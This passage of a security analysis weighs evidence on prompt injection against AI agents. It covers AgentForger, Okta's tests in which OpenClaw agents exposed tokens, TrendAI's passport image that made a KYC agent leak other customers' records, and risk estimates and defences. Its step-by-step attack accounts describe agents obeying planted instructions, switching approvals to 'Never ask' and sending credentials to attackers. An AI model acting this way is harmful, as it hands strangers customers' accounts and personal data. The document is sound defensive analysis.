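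The two remaining explanations imply uncounted losses. The support assistant's log would look normal after an attack, and an investigator might blame a stolen password. The confirmed cases are consistent with uncounted losses, since almost all left public traces: Grok's on X and a public ledger, Cline's on a package registry, and Amazon's in open-source code. A similar theft from a company's private mailbox would leave no public trace.

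Reluctance to report would produce much the same pattern. Cline ignored Khan's private warning for 39 days and acted when he published it, and Alibaba Cloud gave an explanation only after a developer had posted his findings. But a loss of many millions, or one that affected thousands of customers, would be difficult to hide. Poor logs and reluctance to report can therefore explain the absence of small and medium-sized cases much better than the absence of a disaster.

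The evidence suggests that large losses are rare mainly because attackers have easier methods than prompt injection, and secondarily because the best models are becoming more resistant to it. Neither reason is much reassurance to a company whose assistant can hand over an account in one step, because that assistant is itself an easy target.

### The forecast of a major incident

Willison, the most prominent forecaster of a large incident, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*. The same warning appears in the summary of a 2026 interview with him for Lenny's Newsletter. He was referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain how an organisation that breaks its safety rules without consequences comes to treat breaking them as normal.

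In an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025, Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. He argues that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and so remove more checks each time nothing goes wrong. Cline's sorting job fits this description, since it ran with the weakness for seven weeks, more than five of them after Khan's warning.

In May 2026, writing about a new Google agent, Willison acknowledged that "we still haven't seen" the disaster he had predicted. In August he repeated that he had predicted it for 2026, and wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. Anthropic had already announced that all 720 injection attempts by an outside tester had failed against its newest models in Claude Code with auto mode on. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious package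 whose instructions looked like a normal part of setting up a project.

Rehberger's argument has a weakness as a basis for forecasts, because it fits any outcome. A disaster would confirm it, and a quiet year could be explained as luck that makes companies more careless. Quiet years should still count as evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose one person thinks a major incident has an 80 percent chance of happening in a given year, and another thinks the chance is 10 percent. The chance of a quiet year is 20 percent if the first person is right and 90 percent if the second is, which makes it 4.5 times as likely under the second estimate.

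That calculation is about how often disasters happen under the past year's conditions. If companies give many more agents control of payments or customer accounts, the past rate will be a poor guide to the future one.

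## Weighing the evidence on stolen credentials and misused access

The stranger who writes to the support assistant needs no password, because the assistant is already signed in to the customer database and the reset tool. Warnings about AI agents and credentials often mix up two dangers that differ in their defences and in the evidence for them. An attacker might copy a credential and use it himself, or he might get the agent to use it for him.

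### How an agent holds access

An agent that works for one person often has delegated authorisation, usually through a standard called OAuth. Suppose an employee wants an agent to manage her mailbox. The agent's software sends her to the mail provider's login page, where she signs in, enters a code from her phone and agrees to a list of permissions. The provider then gives the software an access token, which it attaches to every request, and usually a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The security firm Huntress says that access tokens for Microsoft 365 last about an hour and refresh tokens up to 90 days.

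The agent never receives her password, but the permissions can be broader than they sound. According to an article in The Hacker News, "Read your mail" covers every message, attachment and shared thread the user can open.

A stored key is simpler. Someone creates an API key for a service and puts it where the agent's software can find it, such as a settings file or a password manager. Anyone who copies the key can usually use it without logging in. One example of such software is OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that the Cline intruder installed on users' machines. Kirk and Daly (2026) note in *Phishing the agent*, a report for the login-software company Okta, that OpenClaw can keep keys in an unencrypted settings file. The agent can also read that file.

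An agent that serves a whole company may have its own identity, such as the support assistant's service account. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) warns that such non-human identities often have elevated privileges and reports that fewer than half of organisations actively secure them.

With any of these arrangements, the risk depends partly on whether the model can read the credential. The support assistant's software adds the database password after the model has asked for a record, so the password never enters the context and no injection could make the model print it. Keeping secrets out of the context prevents this kind of theft but not misuse, because an attacker can still get the model to ask for the wrong record.

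### Why login security does little against a signed-in agent

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It works well against a thief who has only a password, but it does less against one who has a token, because a token represents a login that somebody has already completed. The table compares what common measures do in each case.

| Measure | The attacker has copied a token | The attacker steers the signed-in agent |
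|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | Too late, since the login is complete | No effect, since the agent logged in earlier |
| Changing the password | Often leaves the token working | Often leaves the agent signed in |
| Blocking logins from unusual addresses | Can stop him | No effect, since requests come from the usual software |
| Revoking the tokens | Cuts him off, though an access token may work for another hour | Stops the agent until its owner reconnects it |
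| Deleting the planted text | No effect | Stops that attack |

The last two rows matter most after an incident. If the mailbox agent has saved a malicious instruction in its memory, its owner can revoke every token and sign in again, and still have the same problem the next day.

Misuse can also lead to theft. The stranger who gets a reset link from the support assistant starts by misusing the assistant's access and ends up with a working password for the customer's account. The Cline intrusion probably followed the same course, from a misdirected agent to a stolen publishing token.

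### Okta's tests on OpenClaw

Kirk and Daly's report, published in April 2026, describes several attempts to get credentials out of OpenClaw agents running on different models. In the most elaborate one, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its owner had given it full access to a Mac, including Keychain, where Apple's software stores passwords. He controlled the agent through the messaging app Telegram, and the test assumed an attacker had already taken over his account.

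1. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised his caution and displayed the refresh token in a window on the Mac.
2. He reset the agent, so it no longer had the earlier exchange in its context.
3. He asked for a screenshot of the desktop and told the agent to send it to the Telegram chat. The token was in the picture.

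The agent followed instructions from the account its owner had chosen, and neither the model nor the software could detect that someone else was typing. This was not indirect injection, so a filter that removed every planted instruction from emails and web pages would have made no difference. The test does show that an agent makes an account takeover more useful to an attacker. A stolen Telegram account normally exposes its owner's messages, but this one also exposed his computer.

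Another test involved no hostile instruction. Kirk and Daly set up a website for an imaginary pie business and told an agent to fill in its enquiry form. The agent entered all its stored credentials in the email address field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub access token. It ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose makers had removed the usual restrictions. A criminal with such a form could have collected the credentials without writing any instructions for the model. But few companies would choose this model for an agent with valuable access, and the result is weak evidence about the models they do choose.

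The better-known models behaved inconsistently. One agent refused to provide code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account, then warned that the token was no longer safe and should be replaced. Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so their examples show that such leaks can happen but not how often. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk said that anyone trying to trick an agent has to work "long and slow".

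Tests by the security company Varonis come closer to the support assistant's situation. According to OffSeq's machine-written summary, *OpenClaw AI agent found falling for phishing attacks, spills user data*, OpenClaw agents gave cloud credentials to senders whose identity they had not verified.

Okta sells software for managing agents' identities, and Kirk and Daly conclude that companies like theirs are well placed to solve the problem. Their main advice is still sound, because an agent cannot reveal a secret it doesn't have.

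### An agent created by one link

In July 2026 Zenity Labs described an attack it called AgentForger, which used a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents to let an outsider build an agent in an employee's name. Employees build these agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. The page for creating them accepted a starting instruction in its web address and ran it as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could therefore put an instruction in a genuine ChatGPT link and email the link to the employee.

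The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, with access to Workspace Agents, and she had to have connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack, on an earlier occasion. Then she had to click the link. In Zenity's demonstration, everything else happened without her:

1. The builder created an agent and attached the services she had already connected. No new consent screen appeared, because she had given her consent before.
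2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and set up overlapping hourly schedules, so that the agent would run every five minutes.
4. It started a preview, which acted on her real accounts.

From then on, the agent checked her mailbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed him the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that Zenity then had the agent use the employee's access to search Slack, where it found a username and password for a database and sent them to the attacker. The agent also wrote to colleagues from her Teams account, asking them to log in on a page that the attacker controlled, to steal their credentials too.

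Zenity classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes a person's browser send a request they did not intend. It is also prompt injection, but training the model to rank instructions by their source would not have helped much. The text arrived as if the employee had typed it, so it ranked as a user's instruction, and it included an order to obey the attacker's later emails.

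The approval setting failed for a similar reason. OpenAI states that actions that change something require human approval by default, and that an agent's author can adjust this. AgentForger made the attacker the agent's author, so the attacker could change the setting.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the web address that carried the instruction. The fix stopped the link from delivering an instruction to the builder, but it would not by itself prevent an instruction that arrived some other way from switching off approvals.

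TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no detected abuse. Customers would have had trouble noticing any, because the agent acted under the employee's own name. OpenAI was better placed to look, since every attempt would have opened a page with the attacker's instruction in its address. Zenity, which sells products that detect forged agents, says the flaw affected every organisation that used Workspace Agents with connected services. Those organisations were exposed, but there are no known victims.

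### Forgotten agents and hard-coded keys

Flaws like AgentForger do more damage where agents hold access that nobody reviews. *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, a Help Net Security interview with Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, gives the company's figures on this. Token Security sells security for agents' identities, so it benefits if the figures alarm people. It found that 65.4 percent of chatbots with access to tools had never been used but still had working credentials, and that 51 percent of the actions such chatbots take in outside services rely on hard-coded credentials, meaning keys written into the configuration, rather than OAuth.

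These numbers reflect poor management of agents and keys, which affects the two dangers differently. An agent that nobody runs reads no emails, so nobody can inject instructions into it, but a thief could still copy its key. Hard-coded keys make both dangers worse, because they stay valid until someone replaces them, and an agent that uses one key for every request acts with the same powers whoever is asking.

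Apelblat also describes a hypothetical attack that closely resembles the one on the support assistant. A customer writes that he is locked out of an administrator's account and gives the account number. One agent reads the message and passes the task to a second, which resets the credentials. Neither agent checks whether the sender is allowed to make requests about that account. The message contains only an ordinary request, although Apelblat presents the attack as an example of injection. The flaw is a missing authorisation check, as in the takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's chatbot.

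### A phishing service for comparison

Criminals already have a cheaper way to get tokens. Since February 2026 a service called EvilTokens has sold them the tools for device-code phishing, which exploits a login method meant for televisions and printers:

1. The attacker's software asks Microsoft to start a login for a new device and receives a short code.
2. The victim follows a link in an email to a page that shows the code and a button for Microsoft's genuine login page.
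3. She enters the code, then her password and second factor if Microsoft asks for them.
4. Microsoft sends the access and refresh tokens to the attacker's software.

Multi-factor login doesn't prevent this, because the victim completes it herself. The method is older than the service, since Microsoft (2025) described a campaign in February of that year that used it with fake invitations to Teams meetings. The article in The Hacker News calls the EvilTokens attacks "consent phishing", a term that fits better when a victim grants permissions to a malicious application. The article is a contributed piece that promotes a product for monitoring such permissions.

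According to that article, EvilTokens compromised more than 340 Microsoft 365 organisations within five weeks of its launch. The figure comes from Huntress, which counted 344 in five countries, nearly all of them between 2 and 19 March. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2026), a member of the Huntress team put the period at 16 days. When Huntress first reported the campaign, it did not know who was behind it and wondered whether several groups shared the same servers. It named EvilTokens three days later. Arctic Wolf, another security company, has also seen hundreds of affected organisations.

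CyberScoop reports that Huntress pushed a protective rule to 60,000 Microsoft customer environments during the campaign. If those were roughly the ones it was watching, about 0.6 percent had a compromise (344 / 60,000). Huntress could count only the compromises it could see, so the worldwide total must be higher, though nobody can calculate it from one company's customers. Huntress counted organisations where the attackers had logged in, but they may not have taken data or money from all of them.

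Even so, attackers using one phishing service broke into more than 300 organisations in under three weeks, while the search for real losses from prompt injection found one clear case and one probable one. Part of that gap exists because the phishing was easier to detect. Three internet addresses accounted for about 84 percent of the suspicious logins, so once Huntress had noticed them, it could search all its customers' records for them. An agent misused where it already runs leaves no unfamiliar address to search for. Phishing also works on anyone with a Microsoft account, whereas injection needs an agent that reads outsiders' text and has access to something valuable. The comparison shows that phishing did more damage in early 2026, but not which attack is more dangerous to a company whose agent can reset passwords.

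The phishing campaign continued after Huntress blocked those addresses. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* describes a second wave from another hosting company.

Attackers also target tokens held by connected software. In 2025, they compromised Salesloft's Drift connector and used its OAuth tokens to reach more than 700 companies' Salesforce accounts, according to The Hacker News. Each company had approved the connection. An agent holding many customers' tokens would be an equally attractive target for ordinary theft.

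### What the breach reports record

Two annual reports are the usual sources for how break-ins happen. Their 2026 editions cover different periods and collect their evidence differently.

| | Verizon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from almost a hundred contributors | 602 organisations that had a breach |
| Period | October 2024 to November 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
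| Most common way in | Software vulnerabilities, 31% | Phishing |
| Prompt injection | No share in the executive summary | An average cost, without a number of cases |

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 16 percent of breaches to phishing, 13 percent to the abuse of credentials and 6 percent to pretexting, in which the attacker wins the victim's trust with an invented story. These figures count only the first point of entry, so they understate how often attackers use credentials later in a breach. SpyCloud, which sells data on stolen credentials, notes that attackers used them in 39 percent of the breaches that Verizon classes as system intrusions. Those intrusions make up 61 percent of all breaches, so stolen credentials figured in at least 24 percent of the total (0.39 × 0.61).

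The AI findings in Verizon's summary concern criminals who use AI to prepare attacks and employees who paste company material into unapproved services, rather than prompt injection.

IBM (2026) reports that more than 20 percent of the organisations it studied had a breach aimed at their AI models or applications. The law firm Alston & Bird gives the exact figure as 21 percent, up from 13 percent a year earlier. The two most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27 percent each. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million.

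That average is hard to reconcile with the public record, in which the largest confirmed loss is under $200,000. But IBM's figure includes investigation and lost business, which make up 63 percent of the cost of a typical breach in its study, while the smaller figure is only the value of the tokens stolen from Grok's wallet. IBM's average is still the best sign so far that some companies have had expensive incidents that never became public.

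IBM's figures are weak evidence of how many organisations had incidents caused by prompt injection. Twenty-one percent of 602 is about 126 organisations. If prompt injection belongs in the same list of causes, it accounted for no more than 27 percent of those, or 34, and the true number could be a handful. IBM's published summaries also don't define prompt injection. If the companies counted jailbreaks, or blamed an injection just because an AI application was involved, some of these cases would fail the tests for cause and confirmation.

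IBM, which sells security products, also reports that 92 percent of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. But 60 percent of all the organisations in the study did not use such controls on AI models and data. The difference suggests that access controls help, though the organisations without them may have been careless in other ways too.

### What absence from a report can show

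If attackers had used prompt injection to get in in even 1 percent of the breaches in Verizon's report, the data would contain more than 220 such cases. Investigators who recognised them would be unlikely to leave them out of a summary with a whole section on AI. The report is therefore good evidence against the claim that prompt injection was already a leading cause of breaches in 2025.

Injection's absence from a list of leading causes of breaches is much weaker evidence about the risk to a particular organisation. Suppose 5 percent of organisations run an agent that outsiders can reach and that holds valuable credentials, and injection causes one in ten breaches at those organisations and none elsewhere. If all organisations have breaches equally often, injection would account for 0.5 percent of the total (0.05 × 0.10). It could be missing from the list and still be a serious problem for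 the organisations with such agents.

Verizon's classification could hide cases, as it can in incident databases. Verizon sorts attackers' actions into seven broad categories, such as malware, hacking and social attacks, each with more specific labels. An investigator could reasonably file AgentForger under phishing, because it begins with a link in an email. Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. The theft from Grok's wallet would not count, because it took money rather than data.

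Some victims don't know what happened to them. The previous edition of IBM's study (IBM, 2025) found that 8 percent of organisations could not say whether anyone had compromised their AI models or applications, compared with 13 percent that knew someone had.

Verizon's data end in November 2025, the month OpenClaw first appeared, and IBM's end in February 2026, four months before Zenity reported AgentForger. So neither report can show what has happened since companies began giving agents like these access to their employees' accounts.

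## Weighing the evidence on identity documents and personal data

A leak of personal data can harm people for years because details such as a date of birth can't be replaced, whereas a company can revoke a stolen access token within minutes. Some writers warn that prompt injection puts identities at risk as well as accounts. Ahmad, chief AI scientist at the technology company Thales, gave one of these warnings in *Prompt injection attacks*, an October 2024 article for the trade publication Biometric Update.

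Ahmad writes that attacks on organisations don't usually target users' identities, although the article's title is about why the attacks are "after my identity". She describes an indirect route, in which an attacker gets a model to leak personal data and then uses it for identity theft or fraud. She names no incident and gives no figures, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### From a planted instruction to identity fraud

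In the support assistant's case, the route would begin with the stranger's email. He would get the reset link, log in as the customer and copy her name, address and date of birth. He would then apply for a loan in her name and pass the lender's identity check. The evidence differs greatly from step to step.

| Link | What supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's instruction gets into software that holds personal data | About 140 résumés with explicit instructions in one recruitment company's files, though their authors wanted jobs, not data | Real cases |
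| The model follows the instruction and looks up somebody's data | Laboratory tests, EchoLeak and the attack on Claude's web tool | Demonstrations |
| The data reach the attacker | The same two attacks, and perhaps some of the unnamed incidents in IBM's breach study | Demonstrations |
| A criminal uses leaked personal data for fraud | Accounts of fraud with data from ordinary breaches | Real cases, but not from injection |
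| Someone traces a victim's loss back to an injection | No known case | None |

The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot comes closest to a real example, but the attackers apparently just made an ordinary request.

Few people would dispute that criminals use leaked data, though the detailed accounts often come from companies that sell protection. In *Your regulation-compliant KYC is not enough to protect customer data*, Bulatov lists constant leaks among the main reasons fraud against identity checks has grown. He is chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells document-recognition software. *New AI Bots Are Breaking KYC Checks At Industrial Scale*, from Frank on Fraud, repeats his description of bots that collect stolen passports and driving licences from criminal forums, then mass-produce fake pictures of people holding them.

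If stolen documents are that easy to find, their supply supports the link between leaks and fraud. But it also gives fraudsters less reason to attack an AI agent for more of them, which weakens the argument that criminals will turn to prompt injection.

Ahmad also mentions a shorter route, in which attackers use injection to produce phishing or impersonation messages. A fraudster doesn't need injection for that, because he can have his own model write them. Injection helps him when the message comes from an assistant the victim already trusts, as when researchers got Bing Chat to coax a user into giving a name.

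### Where Ahmad's wording is misleading

Ahmad writes that attackers "manipulate the model" and exploit its "operating system". A language model has no operating system, and an injected instruction changes the model's output without changing its weights.

One of her suggested fixes is to adjust the training data based on what a company learns from unexpected outputs. That might make a later version more resistant, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from looking up dates of birth it doesn't need.

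She also conflates injection with forgery. She writes that if someone presents a fraudulent visual ID, image-analysis software may be able to signal the "injection attempt". But an ordinary forged ID contains false information, not instructions. Software that accepts it has misjudged whether a document is genuine, and may not use a language model at all.

### A passport that exposed other customers' records

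Banks and lenders have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as KYC, for "know your customer". Many let people upload a picture of a passport. In March 2026 Sean Park of TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, showed a conference in San Francisco how such a picture could carry a prompt injection. The researchers' own account, TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, describes a system they built to imitate a bank's:

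1. A customer uploads a passport image through a web page.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into text, which the system stores.
3. An agent running on Claude Code reads the text and picks out fields such as the name, date of birth, document number and issuing authority.
4. The agent writes the fields into a database of customers' passports through an MCP server.
5. A web page shows the customer the stored fields and asks him to confirm them.

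The attacker's passport image contained an extra passage worded like an administrative note about an incomplete record. The OCR software copied the note with the rest of the text, so it reached the agent even though the language model never saw the image. The agent then looked up other customers' recent passports and wrote their details into the issuing-authority field of the attacker's record. The attacker saw those details on the confirmation page.

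The model generated suitable tool calls from the note's description of the result the attacker wanted. The note didn't name a tool or contain any database commands.

Bulatov writes in *KYC in the age of LLMs* that the system sent the data to an external endpoint, but in TrendAI's account the data appeared on the attacker's own confirmation page. By that account, blocking all outgoing connections would not have stopped him from seeing the records.

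The note was hidden text, like the instructions in résumés and scientific papers. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes fonts that display one character while the file stores another. There are fewer ways to hide text in a photograph, because OCR software can only read characters that are in the picture. According to Bulatov, TrendAI's passport used microtext, print too small to notice easily. Hidden instructions have also been found in real theses and a book chapter (*PhantomLint*, 2025), but TrendAI made its passport for the demonstration.

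### How often the passport attack worked

TrendAI used AI agents to write 200 different notes and tested them on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. It charted the outcomes but did not state an overall success rate. Its only written claim about the outcomes is that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one note.

Park makes the result sound stronger in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* when he calls the attack "reproduced across 13 frontier models". He names four vendors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. If there were no others, the more cautious sentence would be true even if only three of the 2,600 runs (about 0.1 percent) had leaked anything. The actual share may be much higher. But 2,600 runs allow only one for each combination of note and model, which is too few to show how reliably any particular note works.

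TrendAI also describes the system inconsistently. Part II calls it a proof of concept, while TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* includes it among three "production environments". Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ at [un]prompted 2026* (2026) refers to a "real-world stack". The components were real products, but the researchers had assembled them.

### The design choices behind the leak

| What the demonstration depended on | What would have prevented this leak |
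|---|---|
| A language model read text from a stranger's document | Software with fixed rules that picks out the fields |
| The same model could call database tools | A model that only returns fields, with an ordinary program to save them |
| The agent could read every customer's passport record | A database rule that limits it to the current customer's record |
| One agent could both read records and write them | Separate agents that pass each other only fixed fields |
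| The issuing-authority field accepted any text | A list of real issuing authorities |
| The customer saw whatever the agent had stored | A check of the fields before the page displays them |

TrendAI traces the leak to the gap between what a customer may see and what the agent may see, which makes the agent another confused deputy. The most direct fix is the database rule called row-level security. Even if the agent then followed the planted note and sent the same query, the database would return only the attacker's own record.

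The steps TrendAI describes don't include checking whether the passport is genuine. A real bank would probably check, and an attacker might have to get his altered passport past that check first.

TrendAI names no production system that shares the whole design. Simonchik (2026), in *The New KYC Threat Model*, notes that TrendAI presented its work as a research demonstration, not a breach of a live service. He works for Incode, which sells identity checks. Companies have little reason to publish the permissions of their internal software, though, so the lack of a known example doesn't show that none exists.

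*AI-Powered Identity Verification and Fraud Detection for Online Lending* (ZenML, 2026) describes an identity check that the Latvian lender Sun Finance launched in January 2026 for a market with about 80,000 loan applications a month. OCR software extracts the text from an ID, Claude Sonnet 4 sorts it into seven fields, and validation rules correct the format of dates, ID numbers and other items. Text from a stranger therefore reaches a language model. But ZenML describes a fixed sequence of steps and no database tools for the model, so an instruction planted in an ID would have no obvious way to retrieve another customer's record.

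An instruction on the ID might still change the applicant's own fields. A fraudster would gain little from this, because he could print the false details on a forged ID.

The selfie check may be a better target for a fraudster. Claude examines applicants' selfies for signs of fraud, and its verdict makes up half of a risk score. The other half depends on whether the background matches known fraud. An application that scores below 38 counts as legitimate. If the scale runs to 100, a selfie Claude rates as certainly fraudulent scores at least 50. If words in the picture led Claude to score it zero, and the background matched no known fraud, the total would be zero. ZenML reports no test of such an attack. The attack would not steal anyone's data, but it could let a fraudster through even if the model had no tools.

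### The argument for keeping language models out

Bulatov responded to the demonstration in May 2026, arguing that an identity check should never give raw document text to a language model and that nothing taken from a document should reach a system with tools. He recommends conventional OCR, which extracts text without treating any of it as a command. OCR Studio sells that kind of software, so it would benefit if banks took his advice.

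His advice about tools is sound regardless of who gives it, because TrendAI's attack could not have worked on a model without access to other customers' records. The ban on language models goes further than the demonstration supports. The OCR software in TrendAI's system correctly copied the planted note, which became dangerous only when an agent with database access read it.

A ban would also rule out the combination that gave the best results, which Bulatov would forbid. In tests on 585 ID images, Sun Finance's new system extracted 90.8 percent of fields correctly, compared with 79.7 percent for the old one, which had no language model. ZenML also reports a 91 percent cut in the cost per document, but warns that the figures come from AWS, which helped build the system and sells the services it runs on. Claude did much worse when it received the images directly, at 61.8 percent, partly because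 it refused to extract personal details from some of them.

His proposal has another limit. Conventional OCR removes the risk of injection, but it doesn't establish that a document is genuine.

### How well identity checks detect forged documents

The best official evidence on forgery comes from the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which tested seven document-checking systems. The testers used genuine Maryland and California IDs, along with forgeries supplied through the department's investigators.

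Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries. The limit was 10 percent, according to Microblink, a vendor that took part. One system accepted 13.8 percent of the forgeries. Another rejected over 97 percent of genuine IDs but accepted more than 10 percent of forged ones, so a forged ID was more likely to be accepted than a genuine one. Microblink says its own system accepted only 0.88 percent of forgeries.

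These rates measure what happens once someone presents a forgery, so they are comparable to the attack success rates in laboratory tests of prompt injection. They don't show how many forgeries banks receive, or how many get past a bank's other checks.

The tests may also understate the problem with newer forgeries. In April 2025 the investor Borys Musielak made a fake passport with ChatGPT and claimed it would pass most automated checks, according to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*. Chris Allgrove, whose company Ingenium tests identity checks, is more cautious. He says in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* that AI-generated IDs still tend to be detectable but have improved dramatically in a couple of years. Kimery (2026) reported in September, in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, that Homeland Security is extending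 its tests to cover AI-generated IDs and deepfakes.

### Camera-feed injection and its numbers

Many identity checks also ask the customer for a live video or selfie. A fraudster can use camera-feed injection to replace it with a recording or an AI-generated face.

In Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Allgrove sorts injection methods into six groups. Four use a fake or modified capture device, such as a virtual camera or a program that imitates a phone. The other two replace the images after a genuine device has captured them. He says phone emulators "mostly don't work" against systems designed to detect injection. Criminals can get help with the other methods, since Allgrove knows of one online community on the subject with 45,000 users. Okunytė (2026) reports on a ready-made toolkit in *This Android toolkit feeds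 fake selfies to KYC systems pretending they're live*.

The published totals are less reliable than the descriptions of methods. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* relays a claim by the vendor iProov that attacks rose 741 percent in a year. Like Google's 32 percent rise in malicious web pages, this figure is given without absolute numbers. A market report by Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence, written for companies that buy and sell detection, forecasts 122 million attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028, but these figures don't measure successful fraud.

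Some products seem to resist the attack. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a 16-day test in which outside hackers failed to get false video past one company's face check, though the companies involved reported the result themselves.

The two meanings of "injection" are easy to confuse in these reports. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), for instance, advises KYC providers to invest in "injection attack detection" as a defence against deepfakes. The 122 million attempts differ from prompt injections in both method and target.

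| | Prompt injection through a document | Forged document | Camera-feed injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | Text that a language model follows | A false or altered ID | False video or images |
| What he wants | Other people's data, or a false verdict | To pass as someone else | To pass as someone else |
| Most useful recent figure | Some leaks in 2,600 runs on a system the researchers built | Five of seven systems over the 10 percent limit | 122 million attempts forecast for 2026 |
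| What the figure leaves out | The success rate, and any use by criminals | The number of forgeries in circulation | How many attempts succeed |

Confusing the two meanings can also lead a company to buy the wrong defence. Simonchik presents Incode's document product as part of the answer to TrendAI's demonstration. The product checks the customer's behaviour, the device's integrity and the document's appearance. A device check could expose a virtual camera, but it would not flag a genuine phone taking a genuine photograph of a passport with tiny instructions printed on it. The appearance check might detect the print, but Incode's published detection rates are for fraudulent documents, not planted instructions.

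The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the harm each success could do. A fraudster who gets a forged passport or a false video past a check can usually open one account in one name. A planted instruction in a badly designed check could expose every record the agent can read, including passport details that other fraudsters could use in forgeries.

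## Estimating the risk for one system and choosing defences

A bank whose agent can read every passport record has far more to lose from one planted instruction than a shop whose chatbot can only talk, even if both use the same model. Each company therefore has to estimate its own risk. For the support assistant, the estimate has four inputs:

expected loss per year = N × m × a × L

- N is the number of hostile messages that reach the model in a year.
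- m is the chance that the model follows one of them.
- a is the chance that the surrounding software then permits the action and completes it.
- L is the loss from one success.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into two inputs, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Four inputs are more useful for choosing defences, because most defences change only one or two of the four.

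### An estimate from assumed figures

To illustrate the calculation, suppose strangers send the assistant 20 hostile emails a month, or 240 a year, the model follows 1 percent of them, and each stolen account costs the company $5,000. The reset tool accepts any address, so a is 1. The table compares this baseline with two improvements: a model that follows only 0.1 percent of hostile emails, and a control that stops 95 percent of harmful resets. The control could be a code sent to the customer's phone, if 5 percent of accounts have no number on file and are therefore unprotected.

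| Assumptions | Success per email | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows 1%, no control | 1% | 2.4 | 91% | $12,000 |
| Model follows 0.1%, no control | 0.1% | 0.24 | 21% | $1,200 |
| Model follows 1%, control stops 95% | 0.05% | 0.12 | 11% | $600 |

The fourth column comes from the formula for repeated attempts, which gives 1 − 0.99^240, or about 0.91, in the first row. An assistant that resists 99 percent of attacks would probably lose an account within the year. The phone code reduces that chance more than a model ten times as resistant does, and both improvements together reduce it to about 1 percent.

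That formula assumes each email succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that there is a 24 percent chance each year that somebody finds a wording that works and uses it ten times. The expected number of successes is still 2.4, but the chance of at least one is 24 percent rather than 91. The expected loss is the safer figure to plan with, because it doesn't depend on how the successes cluster.

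### Which inputs matter most

Halving any of the four inputs halves the expected loss, so the inputs that could be wrong by a large factor matter most.

The risk depends partly on how likely the model is to follow an injected instruction. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan test succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. A smaller model might do much worse. A company deploying an assistant can test it, but only against the attacks its testers think of.

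The number of hostile messages is also uncertain. The company knows how much mail it receives, but it can't count hostile messages that look like ordinary business mail. An attacker with a script could send 2,000 emails a month as easily as 20. Even at a success rate of 0.1 percent, 2,000 emails a month would lead to 24 stolen accounts a year.

An average loss can mislead because the attacker chooses the account. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an administrator and losing it would cost $5 million, administrator accounts add $5,000 to the average loss, roughly doubling it. But an attacker who knows which account belongs to an administrator will target it every time.

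The chance that the software completes the action is the only input the company can measure reliably. An engineer can call the reset tool in a test copy of the system with an address that isn't on file and see whether the tool sends the link. This test doesn't need a language model and gives the same result every time. The company can therefore lower this chance and confirm that it has, but nobody can yet say how often a model will follow wordings that attackers haven't invented.

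### Filters and training

Filters and training both reduce m. A filter is meant to remove or flag planted instructions before the model acts on them, and training makes the model less likely to follow those that get through.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against an attacker that a company might realistically face, one that could not see the model or the defence and learned only whether its planted text had worked. A second language model used those results to rewrite the text over six rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard had stopped every attack from a fixed list, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0 percent of the time. Against another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 percent.

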